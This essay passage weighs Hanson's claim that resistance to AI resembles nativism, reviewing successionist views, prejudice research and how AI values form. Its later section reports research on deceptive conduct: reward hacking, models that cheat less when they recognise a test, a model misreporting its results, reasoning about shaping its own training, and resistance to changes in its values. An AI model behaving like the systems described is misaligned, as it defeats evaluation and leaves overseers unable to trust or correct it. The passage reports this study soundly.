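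Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and reward, also speaks of AIs as children. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit quotes him as saying, "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled." In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that power will inevitably pass to digital minds or enhanced humans. His reasons were that no single authority runs the world and could prevent it, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He added that people could regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or regard them as something other than us and be horrified, and that this felt like a choice. If Sutton is right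 that it is a choice, Hanson is wrong, because a person who chooses to see AIs as strangers may be ungenerous but has not made a mistake.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, relies less on kinship. He hopes for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so valuable in itself that we would gladly let it decide the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the idea that he held in New York in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity carries it like a torch, and that something else might carry it further. A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that he did not mind if humans failed to survive, because human writing had trained the AIs and the human spirit would live on in them.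 Hanson makes the same claim about cultural inheritance but does not draw that conclusion in his essay.

Faggella thinks a successor must earn its place by its moral worth, so an AI that merely obeyed the law and did well in business would not qualify. He has described a worthy successor as standing above man "as man is above rodents". Someone could accept that such a being deserved the future and still object to the paperclip investor taking it.

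Critics have noticed that these ideas have spread. Émile Torres, a philosopher whose work appears in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, counts Moravec, Page and Sutton among Silicon Valley's "pro-extinctionists", who want our species replaced. Torres separates them from "extinction neutralists", who think it matters little whether humans survive once their successors arrive. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Those utilitarians would value the AIs' happiness whether or not the AIs were our children.

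### Whose descendants?

The most direct objection to Hanson came from a blogger who writes about memes, in the older sense of ideas copied from mind to mind. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson confuses several kinds of inheritance. A human being carries many lineages at once, including DNA, gut bacteria and ideas, each with its own generations. AIs will probably inherit our ideas, but they will not inherit our DNA unless we take considerable trouble to preserve it. The blogger therefore sees no evolutionary mistake in protesting against AIs replacing us, because the protesters are defending one lineage against another. The blogger adds that, by Hanson's definition, the gut bacteria we excrete are also our descendants.

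One of Hanson's readers made a similar point with a puzzle about adoption. In it, a tenth of the parents in some species adopt orphans at random. Each adopter raises one child of its own and three orphans, while other parents raise two of their own, so adopters raise twice as many young. But if the habit is genetic, only about a tenth of the orphans carry it, and an adopter raises on average 1.3 young who will also adopt. Keeping pace with non-adopters would take two, so the habit dies out. This is one reason we did not evolve to be keen to raise large numbers of unrelated young.

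Hanson could reply that the result reverses if parents pass the habit on by teaching it. All four young would then learn to adopt, and the habit would spread, as Shaker customs did for a time. So he and his critics are each right about a different kind of inheritance, and selection does not determine which kind anyone should care about. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he insists that he uses the word literally, for any later thing that is similar to an earlier one and caused by it. He accepts that a pebble knocked along by another pebble is technically its descendant, and that novels are descendants of the novels that influenced them. One reader answered that stretching the word does not show why anyone should *care* about such descendants.

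Hanson says the descendants that most deserve indulgence are those that inherit most from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem most likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by this standard. But his opponents fear that AIs will harm our other descendants, so they can accept the standard and still object until someone shows that the fear is groundless.

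It also matters who the parents are. Another reader asked Hanson how most people would feel if a single family, from a different ethnicity and culture, were going to produce all of Earth's descendants. A great-grandchild carries about an eighth of your DNA, but if an AI's training data runs to ten trillion words, someone who has published a million of them has contributed one ten-millionth. I don't think this difference is decisive, because culture is shared, and an AI can absorb a village's proverbs without reading anything by a particular villager. But the firm that trains the AI has an influence much closer to a parent's than the villager does, because it decides which parts of the inheritance to strengthen, what the AI will refuse to do and whose instructions it follows.

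Generations also overlap, and children replace their parents mostly by outliving them. Parents commonly hope for decades alongside their grown children, and few expect those children to take their jobs and buy up their homes. AIs could displace both people who are alive now and their human children. Kulveit calls this a question of basic legitimacy, since "most humans want their children to inherit the future". Hanson can fairly point out that grown children have always put some of their elders out of business. But the parents of a young weaver who ruined the older weavers could still expect their child to look after them.

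### Why the idea appeals

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander opens *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) with the quarrel between Page and Musk, and admits that stories could put him on either side. He would want any successors to be conscious, to exist as separate individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy. Even then he feels some resistance, which he explains by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. He thinks we would be right to fight even if the aliens were as conscious and cultured as we are, and that calling this prejudice would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting colonists to wipe them out.

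Alexander's objection is to the killing, so he would be most willing to accept AIs that did not want to replace us by force. This is a concession to Hanson and Barnett, because AIs that competed lawfully would meet that condition. But Alexander does not expect AIs he could accept to appear by default. He argues that making them takes the same work as making AIs we could trust.

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he is mainly interested in why it spreads. He starts with the discomfort of people who build AI. They know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Many others feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, or trust that progress turns out well. Presenting human replacement as good news addresses all of this, because it makes the builder a hero and the future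 bright. The thought that AIs are our children is one of several ready-made ideas that help people see replacement this way. Kulveit expects the pull to be strongest among those closest to the work. The guests at Faggella's symposium fit that prediction, although an invitation list is weak evidence.

Kulveit traces the successionists' calm to a need for comfort, and Hanson similarly traces his opponents' fear to a misfiring instinct. Both could be right, but that would not show whether AIs are our heirs.

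Kulveit also says that successionists would mostly need force or trickery to get their way. Hanson expects a third route, lawful competition. It would not need most people's consent either, since customers can buy from an AI without a public vote.

### Rivals or offspring

People who want to let AIs compete often compare them with both immigrants and descendants. Barnett, who makes the immigrant comparison, also compares AIs with "a human child or adult" in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. Hanson has continued to use the language of prejudice, publishing a post called *Don't Other AIs* on 25 September 2026. But the two comparisons depend on incompatible descriptions of AIs.

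Immigrants already live alongside natives and may compete with them for work, housing and votes. In Hanson's account, evolved creatures are wary of such coexisting rivals, even similar ones. He exempts AIs from this wariness because they are descendants who have not yet arrived. His argument therefore contains no objection to nativism, since someone could accept it, welcome AIs, and still want to keep immigrants out.

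Unlike the argument from descendants, the argument from immigration requires AIs that already exist and want to trade, because the wrong it describes is done to someone who is being kept out. Before an AI exists, there is no one to keep out. Whether never creating someone can wrong them is a separate question.

Timing makes the conflict worse. In 2023 Hanson thought AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans on most job tasks, so any rivalry seemed far off. Luna already competes with human shopkeepers, though for its owners' benefit. A self-employed AI would be a competitor living alongside us from its first day in business. By Hanson's own reasoning about space, it might then make sense for humans to back their own side. He could answer that children remain our children after they are born, and that parents go on helping grown children who compete with them. But then his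 argument would rest entirely on kinship, which his critics dispute.

The sociologist James Hughes has argued for more than thirty years that minds need not be human to count as persons. He accepts the comparisons of AIs to immigrants and to descendants, but not Hanson's conclusion or Barnett's. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) supports very open borders for people and "a conservative immigration policy for machines". Hughes would welcome human migrants because we know that, as fellow humans, they share our needs and fears and can be as loyal as anyone else. Nobody knows this about machine minds, as their makers admit. Hughes also calls AIs "mind children", but he sees them as the children of billionaires. He would let democratic governments extend legal status to machines as they earn trust, but he does not expect many to qualify soon, and he thinks an elephant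 with an enhanced mind would be far more likely than a machine to fit into our society.

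## Whether people's resistance to AI behaves like prejudice

Hughes, Grace and Allen combine their views on immigrants and AIs differently, but three commentators are a poor guide to what most people feel. The charge of nativism is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers have run surveys and experiments that bear on it. People who are prejudiced against one group of outsiders tend to be prejudiced against others, and prejudice tends to outlast the reasons people give for it. If resistance to AI is a prejudice of this kind, people who fear AIs should also tend to dislike immigrants, and opposition should continue even after AIs meet people's objections.

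### Realistic and symbolic threats

Social psychologists trace much of the hostility between groups to a feeling of threat. Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan's intergroup threat theory distinguishes realistic threats from symbolic ones. Realistic threats are to a group's physical, political or economic well-being, as when people expect newcomers to take their jobs. Symbolic threats are to its identity, norms and values, as when people expect their town to lose its language or religion. *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme* gives these definitions and reports that as people's fear of the virus fell, they avoided outsiders less but remained as prejudiced as before, so wariness can change without a change in prejudice.

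In the theory's terms, jobs and safety are realistic worries about AI, and the loss of human uniqueness is a symbolic one. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* measured the realistic threat people saw in medical AI by asking, for example, whether it would put health workers out of work. The paper adapted its questions from a measure other researchers had used for immigrants and ethnic minorities.

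This does not make fear of AI a prejudice. The theory is about perceived threats, real or not, so a radiologist who is right to expect redundancy gets the same score as one who is wrong. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, say that negative attitudes both help to cause perceived threats and result from them. *Group position and the genesis of threat* (2026) goes further and argues that prejudice against migrants itself produces the threats people perceive. A survey that asks each person only once cannot show whether seeing AIs as dangerous causes dislike of them or results from it.

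An experiment can give better evidence by changing one thing about the AI and measuring how people react. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) compared the effects of thinking of an AI as autonomous (able to act on its own) and as sentient (able to feel). Autonomy, not sentience, made people see AI as harmful. This is some evidence that people fear what an AI might do more than they fear a strange kind of mind, although the study did not measure realistic and symbolic threats separately.

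### Robots and prejudice toward other humans

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) began the most direct research on whether fear of machines and fear of foreigners go together, with two findings that seem to conflict. Among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in open prejudice toward outsiders, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. An op-ed by the same researchers, republished by the University of Alberta, describes these as the countries with the highest density of working robots. Yet in the paper's experiments, thinking about robots usually made people less prejudiced toward other humans.

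The first survey asked 181 Americans recruited online to rate from 1 to 7 how anxious various groups made them. Anxiety about immigrants and about people of another race, religion or sexual orientation was so closely correlated that the researchers averaged the four ratings into one score. But people who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about the human groups (a correlation of −0.18, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), slightly less likely to refuse them as neighbours (−0.16) and less hostile to immigrants (−0.25).

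I would not rely on these correlations. Before running its main models, the team subtracted each person's average answer from their individual answers, to correct for some people's habit of choosing high numbers for everything. But anyone who is above their own average on robots must be below it on something else, so this step pushes the correlations in a negative direction. The survey is better evidence that fear of robots falls outside the usual cluster of prejudices than that people who fear robots more are less prejudiced.

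The experiments avoid this problem. In one, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that automation was largely a myth. Those who read about the rise of robots named an average of 0.38 human groups, out of four, that they would not want as neighbours, against 0.59 for the others. The effect size was 0.22. (An effect size, or *d*, is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small.)

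In another study, 599 people used a 100-point scale to rate how they would feel about members of various human groups as a doctor, a boss, a military commander or a child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the human groups 7.7 points higher than the other half did. Their attitudes toward these groups may have improved, or the groups may only have looked better in comparison with a robot.

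The pay experiment comes closer to measuring behaviour. In it, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members. When all the members were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less on average than white workers. When the community also included robots, the gap fell to $1.29, which is small enough to be due to chance. The smaller gap between Asian and white workers also narrowed, but that change could have been due to chance.

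Jackson and colleagues think this happens because robots remind people of what humans share. To test that, they had 583 people write a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they felt very anxious, or breakfast. They then asked the participants to sort human groups into a box that included themselves or one that didn't. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But the robot essay did not reduce prejudice overall. The researchers suspect that the sorting task distracted people. I give that result more weight than they do, because this was their only experiment that compared robots with both a neutral subject and another source of anxiety.

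A last experiment, which had 607 participants and oversampled Black and Hispanic people, did find an overall effect of 5.2 points on the 100-point scale, and the effect was similar across racial groups. However, participants first read an instruction to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which is a fairly strong hint about the expected answer. The average effect size across all the studies was 0.26.

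Both results can be true, since one concerns a few minutes in a study and the other concerns decades in a country. In the experiments, researchers told participants about the robots, but a worker whose factory cuts staff may never learn how much of the cut was due to machines, and politicians often blame immigrants. *Misattributed blame*, on attitudes to globalisation, points out that neither trade, immigration nor offshoring explains most of the affected workers' troubles. Jackson and colleagues add that it may matter how people picture automation. A humanoid robot on a production line looks like a member of another group, so people unite against it. A self-checkout till looks like equipment, so people think only about competing with each other for the remaining jobs.

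*Automation, immigration and fear* (Axios, 2019) reports that Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested three times whether evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs would change people's views on immigration and trade. It did not, which suggests that ignorance about automation is not the only reason people blame immigrants.

A larger project points the other way from Jackson's experiments. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. Further studies linked this worry to support for tighter immigration policy through perceived threats, both realistic and symbolic. In an experiment described in the Association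 for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, participants chose whom a company should lay off. Those who thought the company was automating laid off a larger share of immigrants than those who thought it was restructuring.

The community in Jackson's bonus task included robots, so the other humans seemed to the treasurers like part of their own group. But participants in the layoff task could dismiss only humans, and they protected natives first.

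Of all these findings, the link between worry about automation and hostility to immigrants best supports the charge of nativism. But people in insecure work have an economic reason to worry about both, even if they aren't prejudiced against machines. Economic insecurity doesn't explain the role of symbolic threat as easily. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that automation challenges people's respect for hard work and self-reliance, so some may see it as an attack on their way of life, as others see immigration.

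### Losing a job to a person or to a robot

A nativist would presumably rather lose a job to a fellow native than to a foreigner. If people felt the same way about machines, they would rather lose a job to a person than to a robot. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports that this preference depends on whose job is lost. According to Workplace Insight (2019), 67 percent of participants preferred a human replacement when they imagined other people losing their jobs, but only 40 percent did when they imagined losing their own.

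The researchers attribute the reversal to self-esteem, since losing to a better worker invites a comparison that losing to software does not. But losing to a robot made people more worried about their economic future. In a Technical University of Munich (2019) press release, Fuchs says that people who lose work to robots need new skills more than they need their confidence restored. He also thinks employee representatives may object less to automation than to outsourcing.

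I find this awkward for the charge of nativism, because people seem least partial to humans when their own jobs are at stake. Observers may prefer a human replacement out of sympathy for workers, since then at least somebody gets the job. But the finding depends on people seeing the robot as something they can't compare themselves with. Someone who lost clients to an independent AI consultant that had built up a reputation and was buying the office next door might compare themselves with it.

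### Objections that a better AI would remove

Opposition that ends when AI improves is hard to call prejudice. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a 2025 working paper in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School measured how much opposition would end this way. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, who each rated about ten of 940 occupations. Participants first said whether they would support automating a job with today's AI, and then whether they would if AI did it better than humans and for less money.

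Support rose from 30 to 58 percent of occupations. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance concerns performance, meaning accuracy, reliability, speed or cost, and will fade as the technology improves. They call the rest a matter of principle. Using a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, they found that people consider automation wrong in 12 percent of occupations however well the AI performs. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the scores: clergy 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64, and file clerks 2.17.

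Hostility to immigrants doesn't usually look like this. Nativists have often feared newcomers more for being good at their jobs, and wealthy families have long hired immigrants to look after their children, which is among the work people are least willing to give to an AI. Objections of principle do exclude AIs for what they are, however capable they become, and humans have a bad history of excluding each other that way. But there may be a good reason for it here. A grieving person may want a priest who has lost someone, and an AI that feels nothing could only imitate sympathy. Whether that reason is sound depends on whether AIs feel anything, which the survey did not try to settle.

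Other research suggests that a minority of people oppose AI on principle. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose the uses of AI it asked about, but that most opponents would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. This could be stubborn prejudice, but it could also be ordinary moral conviction. Many people who oppose the death penalty would still oppose it if it deterred murder. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 applications. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable the applications seemed. Of these, only unnaturalness sounds like dislike of the foreign, since people also judge human employees by the other four.

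### Party, age and education

In the United States, party predicts views on immigration far better than it predicts worry about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup poll that month, 48 percent of Republicans wanted less immigration, against 16 percent of Democrats. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but wording is unlikely to explain why one gap is 32 points and the other is one.

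Politics may matter more when people are asked about AIs with minds. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-making for a future with sentient AI*, found that people's political orientation and their tendency to see minds in AIs both helped predict all their forecasts about such a future.

Opposition to immigration and resistance to AI seem to vary with age in opposite directions. Older Americans are generally keener to restrict immigration. Resistance to AI at work is more common among the young, according to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026). In an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in the United States, Britain and Europe, 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, as did 44 percent of Gen Z employees. Only about 30 percent of those who admitted it cited fear for their jobs. The survey's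 sponsor, Writer, sells AI to companies, and "sabotage" included typing company information into unapproved AI tools, which is hard to see as resistance to AI.

Opposition to immigration usually falls steadily as education rises, but worry about AI follows a different pattern. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* reports that workers with high school diplomas, bachelor's degrees and master's degrees were all somewhat worried about AI's effect on their job prospects, while those with doctorates expected no harm.

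Resistance to AI also differs from nativism in its racial pattern. In 2024, Marketplace's *Workers are worried about AI on the job, study shows* reported that lower-income and minority workers were the most worried about AI, which the researcher Carl Van Horn attributed to their more precarious jobs. Chris Jackson of the polling firm Ipsos thought most Americans had so little experience of AI at work that their answers reflected "people's views of the economic system writ large". On his reading, people who thought the system was rigged expected AI to make it worse, so their complaint was about employers, who are mostly human.

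### Tools, owners and accurate fears

Nearly all this research concerns machines that work for somebody else. Jackson's imaginary community came closest to AIs with their own property, since its robots lived beside humans with roughly equal status and could receive bonuses, but the researchers were studying how people treated the other humans. We can't safely infer from a survey about automated filing how people would treat the paperclip investor. They might be more hostile, because autonomy is what made AI seem harmful. They might also become friendlier once they had an AI neighbour, as people sometimes do with immigrants.

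The studies give only modest support to Hanson's charge of "othering". People do distinguish humans from machines, and thinking about robots can make that distinction more vivid. But much of their resistance depends on how well AI works, and it doesn't divide people politically the way opposition to immigration does. Some people surely do transfer hostility between immigrants and AI, as Allen did in Dallas, but averages cannot show how many.

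Even if every opponent of AI were prejudiced, their fears could still be accurate. In August 1892 the steamship *Moravia* reached New York from Hamburg after 22 of its passengers had died of cholera. Many Americans already despised the Russian Jews who travelled in steerage, and Senator William Chandler used the outbreak to argue for suspending immigration. Health officers had good reason to inspect the ships regardless of this prejudice, but not to hold steerage passengers in worse conditions than cabin passengers.

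Where a fear comes from still affects how much it counts as evidence. If people would fear any powerful machine, harmless or not, then their fear is not evidence that a particular machine is harmful, and they need another reason to think so. For AIs, that reason would have to come from what the AIs want and how they act, which surveys of humans can't measure.

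## How far AI values would differ from ours

Nativists have often predicted that immigrants would never come to think like the people around them. Researchers can test that prediction by surveying the grandchildren of past immigrants. Nobody can run a similar test on AIs yet, but we know something about how an AI acquires its values and how today's models behave.

### How immigrants' values change

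Most of the change comes through ordinary life. An immigrant who wants to keep a job usually has to learn the language and get on with colleagues. Children change faster because they go to school with native classmates, and many later marry outside their parents' group. Among Asian American newlyweds in 2015, the Pew Research Center found that 24 percent of immigrants and 46 percent of those born in the country had a spouse of another race or ethnicity. For Hispanic newlyweds, the figures were 15 and 39 percent.

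The first names immigrants give their children are a rough measure of how fast they assimilate. In *Do Immigrants Assimilate More Slowly Today Than in the Past?* (2020), the economists Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson scored names by how much more common they were among immigrants than among natives. They found that immigrants closed about half the naming gap with natives after 20 years in the United States, and that the pace was about the same a century ago as it is now. Immigrants from poorer countries started by choosing the most foreign names and were among the fastest to change.

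Names are weak evidence about values, because a family can name a daughter Emily and keep its views on divorce. *Culture: Persistence and Evolution* (2019), by Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli, gives more direct evidence by comparing the survey answers of successive generations of Americans of European descent. Attitudes to cooperation, redistribution, premarital sex and children's independence moved toward the American norm rather quickly, while deep religious beliefs, political orientation and some family values moved very slowly. In a 2012 study of Muslim migrants in Western countries, Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart found that the migrants' social values were on average about midway between those of their origin and destination countries.

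Garett Jones, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks economists have made too much of the evidence for convergence. In *The Culture Transplant* (2022) he argues that migrants bring attitudes to trust, saving and government that persist in their descendants and affect how rich a country becomes. He draws on Louis Putterman and David Weil's finding that the early history of a population's ancestors predicts its present income better than the early history of the place where it lives. He notes that natives change too. Americans took up spaghetti, and he thinks they can take up migrants' attitudes in the same way.

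Alex Nowrasteh and Benjamin Powell had already disputed the economic part of this in *Wretched Refuse?* (2020). Their strongest example is Israel in the 1990s, when immigrants from the former Soviet Union increased the population by about a fifth. They had grown up under communism and could vote almost at once, yet Israel's economy became freer over the decade. This is only one country, though, and most of the migrants had a tie to it before they came. Giavazzi and his co-authors offer a more general reply on persistence. They found noticeably more convergence when they followed families past the second generation, where many studies stop.

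So the nativist prediction is mostly wrong, although Jones is probably right that some of immigrants' traits persist. But natives also differ on the traits in dispute, such as how much they trust strangers. No one in this debate thinks immigrants arrive wanting something no native has ever wanted.

The evidence also comes from humans. School and marriage change people who grew up disposed to copy those around them, want friends and feel shame, and who depended on adults for years. An AI has no such childhood, so its resemblance to us has to come from how its developer trains it.

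### How an AI gets its values

Developers of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude begin with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. They train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting the numbers slightly after each wrong guess. To predict well, the network has to capture how nurses, novelists and swindlers write, including a good deal about what they want. At this stage it can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well, and it has no steady character of its own.

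The developer then chooses one of these characters and trains the model to play it. Staff write sample answers for the model to imitate. Human raters, or another AI that follows a written set of principles, compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward the model when it succeeds at tasks a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

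Someone who expects AIs to be wholly alien should find the first two stages somewhat reassuring. Models learn from human writing, including most of what people have written about kindness, fairness and promises. Developers can also inspect a model's behaviour and retrain it, a power no host country has over an immigrant's mind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He says he would probably choose what an older model, Claude 3 Opus, would want after long reflection over what a median human would want, though he considers it a close decision. He remains very worried about future models.

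Training AI on task rewards is one reason to worry that its values would differ from ours. Suppose one model writes good code because it wants the user's software to work, while another aims only to pass the tests. Both earn the same reward until the second model exploits a flawed test, so the developer can't tell them apart by their scores before then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base a much larger argument on this gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), one of their core claims is that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it was trained or evolved. The usual illustration is contraception. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it did so by giving them a desire for sex, and once people could have sex without having children, many did.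 Contraception illustrates the gap well but is a poor guide to its size, since most people who use it still love the children they have.

Researchers know little about which parts of training produce which traits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception, proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The paper says that arguments on the subject are still mostly qualitative.

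### What tests of today's models have found

In ordinary use, AIs express values that employers commonly look for. Saffron Huang and her colleagues at Anthropic collected 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, and kept about 308,000 in which Claude had to do more than state facts. Their paper, *Values in the Wild* (2025), lists 3,307 values that Claude expressed. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28 percent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 percent, mostly when users wanted something unethical.

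That is decent evidence about how Claude behaves at work, but weaker evidence about what it would do with its own money, just as you can't tell much from a shop assistant's manners about how they vote or spend. The researchers also used a Claude model to identify the values, so it may have missed some that it shared.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looks for the values behind models' polite answers. The team had models choose between pairs of outcomes many thousands of times, then worked out which set of preferences best explained the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they had a stable ranking of outcomes. Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives, though it may deny any such preference if asked directly. Larger models were also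 more opposed to changes in their own values.

Probably nobody at OpenAI chose that ranking of lives, so if it is real, training left values in the model that its makers neither wanted nor noticed. But GPT-4o may have had no settled preference. A model that must pick A or B cannot answer that all lives are equal, and small habits in how it picks could look like a preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to questions about cultural values shifted with trivial changes in how the questions were presented.

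Newer models pose another difficulty, because they increasingly recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. Fable 5.2 also looked remarkably honest on a wider set of tests, but a closer reading showed that in some runs it had misreported the numbers in its own code.

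People also behave better when they know someone is watching, so this isn't an alien trait, but it does make the tests less informative. OpenAI has reported that, after heavy reinforcement learning, one of its models reasoned so elaborately about how its answers might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was being tested.

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considers how its present actions would shape later models. Højmark and Newman (2026), two researchers at Apollo, noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they describe the model reasoning that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the habit. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tasks did not mention training.

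In the examples Højmark and Newman give, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A person who refuses to tell a first lie for fear of becoming a liar reasons in a similar way, and most of us would admire that. Højmark and Newman are concerned because a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well until training ended, and keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of attempts to work out what the graders would reward. They found it in a finished model and want outsiders to look for it during training, when it would matter most.

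Anthropic has published the most detailed case that a company's models are safe in this respect. Its *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have seriously bad aims that they hold in every situation and that the company has failed to notice. The report gives four supporting arguments, rating two as making such aims "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could undermine more than one of the arguments at once. Suppose each of four checks would miss a bad model one time in five. If the checks are independent, all four will miss it one time in 625, but if they all miss it on the same occasions, because the model recognises the tests, the figure stays at one in five. According to one security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the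 company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their access was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

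Most of this testing is meant to find models that would cause a disaster. A model could pass every such test and still want things that few humans care about, which would matter a great deal once it had money to spend. The paperclip investor, for example, would have no reason to sabotage anyone. We have a century of evidence on such everyday differences for immigrants, but for AIs we have only a few years of evidence about their use as tools at work.

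### Hanson's comparison with future humans

Hanson thinks critics should compare far-future AIs with far-future humans, but they compare the strangest far-future AIs with the humans of today. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs this argument as two claims: AIs will be more like us than critics expect, and future humans will be less like us. If both are true, we have no good reason to fear AIs more than our distant descendants, and doing so is arbitrary favouritism toward our own group.

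Hanson begins his case for the first claim with customers, who prefer AIs that act as if they shared human values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson compares this to schooling, where adults require children to act as if they had certain values and most of them eventually do. Hanson expects AIs to inherit our disagreements as well as our manners, and to keep arguing about Plato and Aristotle with real feeling.

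Some of that inheritance might last a long time. Hanson gives the examples of city locations and the choice of computer languages, which persist long after the original reasons for them are gone. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* similarly argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. OpenAI says its Model Spec is meant to apply only up to three months ahead.

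The second claim is about value drift, which is change in a society's values over generations that its earlier members did not choose. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumes that human culture is very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the speed, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty. People alive today could then share the world with human descendants who have quite different values and much more power, even if nobody built an advanced AI.

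In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson lists changes that would dismay many people from the past: we have stopped worshipping their gods and honouring their lineages, we talk back to our elders, and we put romance ahead of duty to family. He also thinks that argument had little to do with these changes, and that people's values adapted to new ways of life as they became farmers and later became rich.

The research on immigrants partly supports Hanson. If a family's views on premarital sex can move most of the way to the American norm in a few generations, human values change fairly easily, and nothing guarantees that we would like every change. Someone who relies on that flexibility to argue for welcoming immigrants cannot deny it when Hanson asks about humanity's future.

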